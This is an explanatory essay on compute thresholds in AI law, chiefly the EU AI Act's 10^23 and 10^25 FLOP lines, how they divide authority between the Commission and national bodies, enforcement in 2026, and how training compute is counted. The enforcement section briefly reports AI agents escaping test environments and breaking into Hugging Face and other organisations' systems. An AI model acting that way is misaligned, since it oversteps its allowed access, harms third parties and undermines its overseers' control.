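# Compute thresholds and the division of authority over frontier AI training

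## What a compute threshold is and how it can divide authority

A compute threshold is an amount of computation that, when used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, triggers a legal consequence. A developer below the threshold may have few or no obligations to the authorities, while one above it may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, or answer to a different regulator. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) traces the first working example to October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the European Union had included a threshold of 10^25 operations in its AI Act, and California and New York have since adopted their own thresholds.

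Thresholds are common in law. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study written for the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Compute thresholds for AI differ from other legal thresholds in the quantity they use.

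### What gets counted

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The usual unit for this arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored as a whole number and a scale (for instance, 12.345 as 12345 × 10^-3). Training compute is the total number of operations used to make the model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A chip's speed is a different quantity, the number of operations it performs per second.

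*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would therefore need about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week, or 5,300 to reach it in ten weeks. In practice it would need more, because chips don't run at their full rated speed.

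Laws differ on which operations count toward the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the first large run, because fine-tuning a general-purpose model afterward usually added about 1% more compute and at most about 14%. The AI Act counts more than pre-training. A year after Heim and Koessler's proposal, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study Heim co-wrote for the European Commission, also recommended a broader count, which by default includes every computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model. By then, reinforcement learning, which improves a model after pre-training by rewarding good answers, had become more important, so counting only pre-training missed more of the compute.

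Four round numbers recur in the laws and proposals, each a power of ten:

| Training compute | Legal use | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: level from which a model with general abilities counts as a general-purpose AI model. US: lower reporting line for models trained mainly on biological sequences (revoked) | Two models above it in 2017, more than 200 by 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B |
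| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York: frontier models. US: Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | About five times the compute of GPT-4 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Proposals only | About fifty times the compute of GPT-4 |

Most of the figures for models' training compute are outside estimates, since developers seldom publish their totals. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an Austrian regulator's estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Actual costs are much higher, because they assumed cheap chip rental and left out staff and every run except the final large one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost "much more" than $100 million.

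### Why lawmakers chose compute, and why they call it a proxy

The most practical attraction of a compute threshold is probably its timing. A developer works out the size of a training run in advance to budget for it, so it knows before the run starts whether the model will cross the threshold. Test results are available only once a model exists, and the number of users only once it is on the market. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a regulator can hardly impose rules on training data if the developer learns only after release that the rules applied. Early knowledge also lets a developer guard the model against theft during training.

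Compute is also expensive, so a high enough threshold keeps most people outside the law's scope. A university group or a small start-up can't spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run, so the law wouldn't apply to it even without a special exemption. Company size would be a poor test. A headcount threshold could miss a small organisation that builds a very influential model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek did, and it would catch large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out.

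Training compute is also linked to capability. Researchers have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. More compute, with matching increases in data and parameters, gives lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. This link makes a compute threshold harder to evade than one based on a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test without losing much capability elsewhere, but using less compute with the same methods makes the whole model worse. Outsiders can also check to some extent how much compute a developer used, because cloud companies that rent out chips already bill by the chip-hour and don't need to see the model's design to do so.

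Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each of these correlations is loose. During the development of GPT-3, for example, models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved abruptly, though their loss had been falling all along. Risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself.

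Some dangerous models are too small for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to catch. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for poisons. In under six hours, it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. The article also cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a result that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23, far below an unchanged threshold.

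The most recent objection is that training-compute thresholds ignore inference, the computation a finished model performs when it answers a question. A developer can get better results without further training by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try many answers and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that relies more on inference. These figures are illustrative and not based on an experiment, but neither the AI Act's threshold nor that of Executive Order 14110 counts inference. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat pre-training compute as a case study in how a proxy goes wrong, but grant that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

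Most of these writers roughly agree that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then decide what safeguards they need. The computer scientist Sara Hooker is more critical and doubts that the relation between compute and risk is stable enough to rely on. I think the fast growth of inference has strengthened her case since 2024, though no rival measure is yet both available early and inexpensive to apply.

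### Duty thresholds and dividing thresholds

A duty threshold determines which obligations apply, regardless of who enforces them. For example, a country's only AI ministry might require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety plan. A firm that uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a plan and one that uses 9 × 10^25 would not, but both would deal with the same ministry.

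A dividing threshold determines which authority is in charge. In a federation, for example, provinces might license all models trained with up to 10^26 FLOP, while a federal agency licenses all models above that under identical rules. A firm that crosses the threshold would have the same duties but a new licensor, with different officials and appeal courts, and perhaps a quite different view of how strict the rules are.

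A compute threshold can help determine both which models are regulated and which government regulates them, and public debate often conflates the two questions. Sexton, who writes for the American think tank Third Way, starts from the FLOP figures in European and state law, argues that any definition of a frontier model must keep up with the technology, and concludes that the power to define it belongs with the federal government. Each claim may be right, but the two questions can be settled separately. Congress could keep the 10^26 FLOP threshold and take enforcement away from the states, or leave enforcement with the states and replace the threshold with a capability test. Sexton supports federal control because developers release models across state borders and only the federal government can guarantee one standard. That argument is equally strong whether or not the law measures compute.

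The distinction matters because the arguments for using compute mostly support duty thresholds, and only some of them also apply to thresholds that divide authority. Mistakes are tolerable in a duty threshold that serves as a filter, because closer tests follow and can release a harmless model from the strictest duties. If a threshold assigns a model to the wrong regulator, that regulator keeps authority over it unless the law provides for a transfer. But a threshold that divides authority doesn't need to track risk as closely. It mainly has to let the firm and both regulators determine, early and in the same way, which side of the line a model falls on. Compute is comparatively good for this, at least for models well clear of the line.

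When a threshold divides authority between regulators, they also have a stake in where it is set, since a lower threshold gives more models to the regulator above it. This is one reason to have someone other than the regulated firms or the competing regulators set it. A legislature might write the number into a statute, or several governments might agree on it in a treaty. The firms and regulators may still have to apply the threshold, with the firm adding up its computing operations and the regulator checking the total. By contrast, AI companies set and apply the thresholds in their own safety policies, and can change them.

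Laws often combine a set number with a power to change it. Executive Order 14110 set 10^26 as an interim figure and let the Secretary of Commerce change it. The AI Act sets 10^25 in its text but lets the Commission, which also supervises the models, amend it. A number that is left unchanged becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

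### Four kinds of dispute

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model, but a regulator estimates 1.2 × 10^25. They could disagree about any of four things, and resolving one doesn't settle the others.

People may disagree about where to set the threshold, since it will cover harmless models if it is too low and miss dangerous ones if it is too high. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as training runs grow. Sexton cites a count of at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 and only a handful above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, with 90% confidence, between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A threshold that moved with the field, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, would cover a median of only 14 to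 16 new models a year. That is close to the 10 to 20 most advanced models that Erben and colleagues want a threshold to single out. However, developers could no longer look up the number in a statute, and a rival's larger run might change it.

People who accept the threshold may still disagree about how to measure training compute. The developer may have left out the computation that produced its synthetic training data, or the regulator may have assumed that the chips ran faster than they did. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for this measurement. The method hardly matters for a model at ten times the threshold, but here the two estimates differ by a third, and the choice of method determines whether the model exceeds the threshold.

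Someone then has to decide borderline cases. The developer's compute figure might stand unless the regulator disproves it, the regulator's might stand until a court overturns it, or an independent panel might decide between them. Even a perfect counting method wouldn't remove the need for someone to decide, because the parties could still disagree about the facts it applies to, most of which are in the developer's records.

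Parties may agree that a model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and still dispute who has authority over models above and below the threshold. A state may claim that its law covers a model of which a federal agency considers itself the sole regulator. Further measurement cannot settle this dispute because it concerns legal power, which depends on a constitution, a statute or a treaty.

### Seven questions to ask of any line

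The same questions apply whether a line runs through a population of AI models, an ocean or a stock of uranium.

1. Who set the line? The parties will trust it less if one of them chose the number.
2. What does it measure? The quantity may be the thing that people worry about or, like compute, only a stand-in for it.
3. Who does the measuring? *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recalls an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered, and warns that such a policy may fail because hardly anyone turns out to be.
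4. Who decides a dispute? This may be the regulator, a court, an expert body or nobody.
5. What happens just below the line? A firm might stop slightly short of it, or split one project into several parts that each stay under. Some laws let a regulator reach down for a particular case.
6. How is the line changed? Heim and Koessler point out that even the right direction can be unclear: better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, while cheaper chips and evidence that the models it catches are safe are reasons to raise it.
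7. Who is not bound by it? Developers can rent computing power remotely, so data centres may move to a country that never accepted the line.

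## The European Union: the Commission, national authorities and two compute lines

The European Union has two compute thresholds for AI models. The European Parliament and the member states' governments set the higher one, 10^25 FLOP, in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which they adopted in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added the lower one, 10^23 FLOP, in guidelines published in July 2025. Most of the public argument concerns the higher threshold, because providers of models above it have the strictest duties. However, the Commission supervises providers on both sides of that threshold, so compute affects the choice of supervisor only at 10^23 FLOP.

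### What each threshold does

Chapter V of the *EU AI Act* sets out the duties of firms that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive powers to enforce that chapter and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. National authorities can't use these powers themselves, but they may ask the Commission to use them when they need help with their own tasks. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission interprets its exclusive powers as covering providers of all general-purpose AI models, with or without systemic risk.

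A firm therefore comes under the Commission when its model meets the definition of a general-purpose model. That definition depends on "significant generality" and the range of tasks a model can do, with no numerical threshold, and a great many firms have to judge for themselves whether they are covered. The Commission decided that a precise list of capabilities wasn't feasible, so it chose a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

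The facts about a particular model can override the rule in either direction. If a firm uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech, the model exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it is too narrow to count as general-purpose. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does count if, exceptionally, it can handle a wide range of tasks. The guidelines also don't bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act, so a provider that disputes the Commission's threshold can argue from the Act's own definition.

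The Commission thus chose a number that helps determine the extent of its own jurisdiction, though there is little sign that it used the choice to expand it. It changed the figure after a public consultation, having concluded that the models below 10^23 FLOP on its original list of examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it didn't think the law should cover. It can change the figure again by revising the guidelines, without a vote in Parliament.

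The supervisor stays the same above 10^25 FLOP, but the provider has more duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25, a provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against attackers. Systemic risks are, roughly, those that come with the abilities of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from most of the documentation duties, but only below 10^25.

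### From presumption to reassessment

Articles 51 and 52 govern how a model enters and leaves the systemic-risk class. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that they are high-impact once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If a provider plans a training run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, its model therefore starts in the class, and the provider has to argue for its removal.

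A provider's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run begins, so the two weeks can run out before training has started. The provider must give its own estimate to two significant figures and describe how it reached that figure. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep tracking its use of compute for the rest of the model's life, in case later training takes the total over the threshold.

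The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission decides. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details of the model's design, data and expected use of tools. A provider can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, and a model that needs them still poses the risk.

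The provider's remaining argument is that its model isn't among the most advanced, and this argument gets stronger with time. The Commission judges "high-impact capabilities" by comparing a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. In 2023, when GPT-4 led the field with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a model at 1.1 × 10^25 would have had a weak case. The same model has a much better case at the end of 2026, even though the Act's threshold hasn't changed.

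A provider's duties apply while the Commission considers its arguments, and if the Commission rejects them, the duties count from the moment the model qualified. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then change its decision.

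The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the provider's duties begin once it is told of the decision. If a provider crosses 10^25 FLOP and doesn't report it, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then apply from the time of the crossing, and the provider risks a fine.

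A provider of a model designated on the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission decides every contested step in this sequence under guidelines it wrote itself, but the EU courts can review its decisions. Under the EU's founding treaties, a provider can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, normally within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. Fines get a fuller review, because Article 101 of the Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase them. The Commission's decision is probably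 final in practice for a provider just above the threshold, since its model may be out of date before the judges reach the case.

### Authority over the systems built on a model

People usually use a model as one component of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications. The Act has separate rules for these systems. It bans some practices, requires chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and puts detailed duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale obey the law, enforce most of these rules, and the AI Office enforces the rest. The division depends mainly on whether the same company made both the model and the system.

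That test was already in the original Article 75, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*. If the same provider had developed both the model and the system, the AI Office had "powers to monitor and supervise" the system. Article 75 had no provision on whether a national authority could also act in such a case.

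Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, settled this in July 2026. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for such systems. It also extends the test from a single provider to a corporate group, so a firm can't change its supervisor by having one subsidiary train the model and another build the product. The amendment adds AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. The Commission already supervises those companies under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The new competence starts on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

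Some systems stay with national authorities even where one company made both the model and the system:

- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts;
- systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- high-risk systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, where the Act already assigns a specialised supervisor;
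- systems for the administration of justice.

According to the amendment's recitals, published on EUR-Lex, these exceptions exist because responsibility should stay with national authorities, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor. The recitals also leave most deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system, under national supervision. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems used by the EU's own institutions.

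Giving one authority exclusive powers can leave another unable to act on a problem in its own country. The amendment is meant to soften this by letting a national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises send the Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it won't. It must also notify a country's authority before restricting a system on that country's market. However, it doesn't have to agree with the national authority, and Article 75 has no procedure for cases where both authorities claim responsibility for a system or both deny it.

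Compute affects who supervises a system indirectly. The AI Office supervises a system that isn't part of a large platform only if the model inside it is general-purpose, and the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether it is. Suppose a company trains a simple language model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and sells a chatbot based on it. If the model is as limited as its size suggests, Chapter V doesn't apply to it and a national authority supervises the chatbot. The company then trains a successor with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The AI Office now supervises the company as a model provider and also takes over supervision of the chatbot from the national authority. This is the closest EU law comes to dividing authority by a compute threshold, but the threshold only creates an expectation, which the model's actual abilities can override. If the company later goes from 9 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the division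 of authority stays the same.

### One lending tool, two supervisors

Banks are a good test of the division because they have their own supervisor and because, as the ECB (2026) noted in an opinion on the amendment, they increasingly rely on both high-risk and general-purpose AI. Suppose a bank wants a program that reads loan applications and scores each applicant's creditworthiness. The Act classes such a tool as high-risk.

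In one version, the bank's engineers build the tool on a model rented from an AI company. The bank is then the provider of the system as well as its user. The AI company made the model but not the tool, so the AI Office has no authority over the tool. Article 74(6) of the Act puts the tool under the national authority that supervises the bank's financial business. The AI Office deals only with the AI company, and only about the model.

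In the other version, the AI company builds the same tool on the same model and licenses it to the bank. The company now provides both the model and the tool, so the AI Office supervises it for both. The exception for financial institutions doesn't apply, because it covers systems that those institutions provide, and the AI company isn't one. The bank's national supervisor still oversees how the bank uses the tool, because the bank is a deployer outside the company's group.

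| Who builds the tool | Supervisor of the model's provider | Supervisor of the tool's provider | Supervisor of the bank's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank, on another firm's model | AI Office | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| The model's own provider | AI Office | AI Office | National financial supervisor |

Suppose the tool gives unfairly low scores to applicants from one region. The financial supervisor's powers depend on who built the tool, even if the applicants, the model and perhaps the code are the same. If the bank built it, the supervisor can investigate the whole tool. If the supervisor needs information about the underlying model that it can't get from the AI company, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. If the AI company built the tool, the supervisor can examine how the bank uses the scores, but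 for a fault in the design it has to send a request to the AI Office and may wait four months to hear whether the AI Office will take the case.

If a bank trained its own general-purpose model and built the tool on it, the exception would apply and the financial supervisor would continue to oversee the tool. A bank that modifies someone else's model heavily enough can also become a model provider, under rules tied to how compute is counted. Most of the duties in this example do not apply yet, because the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027.

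### Whether to move the 10^25 threshold

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends less essential parts of a law without a new vote on the whole. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Neither can substitute its own number under this procedure. The Commission may also keep the threshold at 10^25 and add other indicators or benchmarks.

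So far, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and governments wanted it updated. He described it as a product of 2023 technology and wrote that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The Act's definition supports the complaint, because it reserves the class for capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, and a class with dozens of members, many well behind the leaders, no longer fits. Sexton had counted at least 30 models by June 2025, already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. That list would be a better source than outsiders' counts, though it would omit models whose providers had rebutted the presumption.

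A low threshold also creates more work for the AI Office. Its staff must read each notification and answer each rebuttal with a reasoned decision, with a right of reply. An office with few specialists may do better to assign them to the five or six companies with the most capable models.

The strongest reason for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when a rival trains a bigger one. If a model trained with that much compute could help an attacker in 2023, a model with the same abilities can do so in 2026. A new model trained with the same compute is probably more capable, because algorithms have improved. So if the threshold was right in 2023 and the concern is absolute capability, it should be lower now.

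Predictability also matters, and Bertuzzi weighs it against the need to adapt. Companies plan training runs many months ahead, and a provider that has built a compliance team around one threshold won't welcome a different one. But this is a weaker argument against raising the threshold than against lowering it, because few companies will object to having fewer duties.

The two sides disagree partly about who should carry the burden of proof. At present, the provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to show that the model doesn't belong in the class. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the Commission would have to show that the model does belong, through a designation. Every doubtful model between the old and new thresholds would then be exempt by default instead of covered. This might not matter much if the AI Office had enough staff to examine the whole range and designate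 the worrying cases. With a small staff, which is a reason to want a higher threshold, the office would probably miss some, so raising the threshold would be riskier.

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have acted on the threshold since April, by delegated act or otherwise. A summary of the July amendment on Mondaq, a site where law firms publish commentary, lists new deadlines and new powers for the AI Office among the key changes, but nothing about the threshold.

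### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could only talk to companies until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office can escalate. It can first demand documents and information. If these don't suffice, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the provider to fix any problems it finds and, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

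Under the procedural rules it adopted in July, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the Commission can ask for a model's weights (the parameters that training produces), its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can require the provider to switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Later in the process, a provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to answer, and its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file.

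It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. In May 2026, Christoph called it "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and described its unit for systemic-risk models as small. He cited a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendment then gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. A recital states that the Commission should provide adequate staff and money, but it sets no budget. Some help has come from outside. The Brussels Times, in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, reported that the Scientific Panel had met for the first time with 60 independent experts, and that the AI Office had appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced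 models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

In July, shortly before the powers arrived, AI agents running on two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that the AI Office planned a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission asking it to show more resolve. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

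The first formal step came within weeks, when the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

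The requests largely match the two thresholds. One set asked about safety and security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, which mainly concern models above 10^25 FLOP. The other asked about copyright and the summary of training content, which are obligations for every provider of a general-purpose model. Mondaq reports that the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies, all of which had failed to publish a detailed summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. But a Commission spokesman quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gave that figure for all the requests combined. If Mondaq is right, most of the companies the AI Office first targeted received requests because they provide general-purpose models, and the 10^25 threshold mattered little.

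By October the press was naming OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was "investigating" both companies over the hacking incidents, and added that lawyers contested the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue, for example, that a model which escapes from a test before its release isn't yet covered. The Commission could answer that it counts a model's life from the start of pre-training and expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout. The company's argument would be harder to make for a model already on sale in the EU, wherever its provider is based.

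The word "investigating" probably overstated the legal position. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, which Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, explained to Portuguese journalists a few days later. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. All the companies had answered the August requests on safety, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that information requests always come first and that investigations were "also possible", which suggests that no formal proceedings were open.

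She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although providers must report serious ones, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents had been doing. This is awkward because the system relies on providers for most of its facts, including training compute counts and incident reports.

No fine or finding of a breach under the Act seems to have followed by early December 2026. On 2 December, when a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect, the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta requests for information about "nudification" apps. However, it sent them under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission has been enforcing that law against large platforms since 2023.

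## Counting the compute of a model near the line

A provider that has to tell the European Commission whether its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP must calculate the total, either from the model's design or from the work its chips do. An annex to the Commission's guidelines sets out both methods.

### The two formulas

The architecture-based method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data. For most large language models in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the formula is:

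C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. Text counts each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The 6 comes from the two steps of training. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four more.

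The hardware-based method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach on average. Chips never reach their peak speed for long, because they wait for data and for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models. Their study is in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published to help put the AI Act into practice.

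### Three worked counts

Meta and DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to calculate the training compute of two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Both are now old, but they make good examples because they fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The third run in the table is hypothetical. It uses 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, for 60 days (5,184,000 seconds).

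| Training run | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Invented run, 40% utilisation | 5,000 × 5,184,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Invented run, 30% utilisation | 5,000 × 5,184,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.30 | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

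Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, so the choice of counting method hardly affects whether it crosses the line. The simple formula leaves out some of the computation that relates distant words in long texts. Erben and colleagues included it, which raised the total by 6% or 7%, to 4.06 × 10^25 operations. The hardware method also gives a plausible answer. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and large training runs usually last two to four months.

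DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold if P counts only the parameters active for each token. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that it consists of many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, since the token doesn't use the others.

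The hypothetical run crosses the threshold at 39% utilisation. A provider that expects 38% when it plans the run has no duty to notify, but it would have one if better engineering raised that estimate by two percentage points. The Commission assumes 50% in one of its examples, and at that rate the hypothetical run would use 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the 5,000 chips worked on 8-bit numbers at 30% utilisation, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 7.7 × 10^24. Equal counting seems fair because Erben and colleagues report that lower precision reduces a model's performance only slightly when the number of operations stays the same.

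### The permitted margin of error

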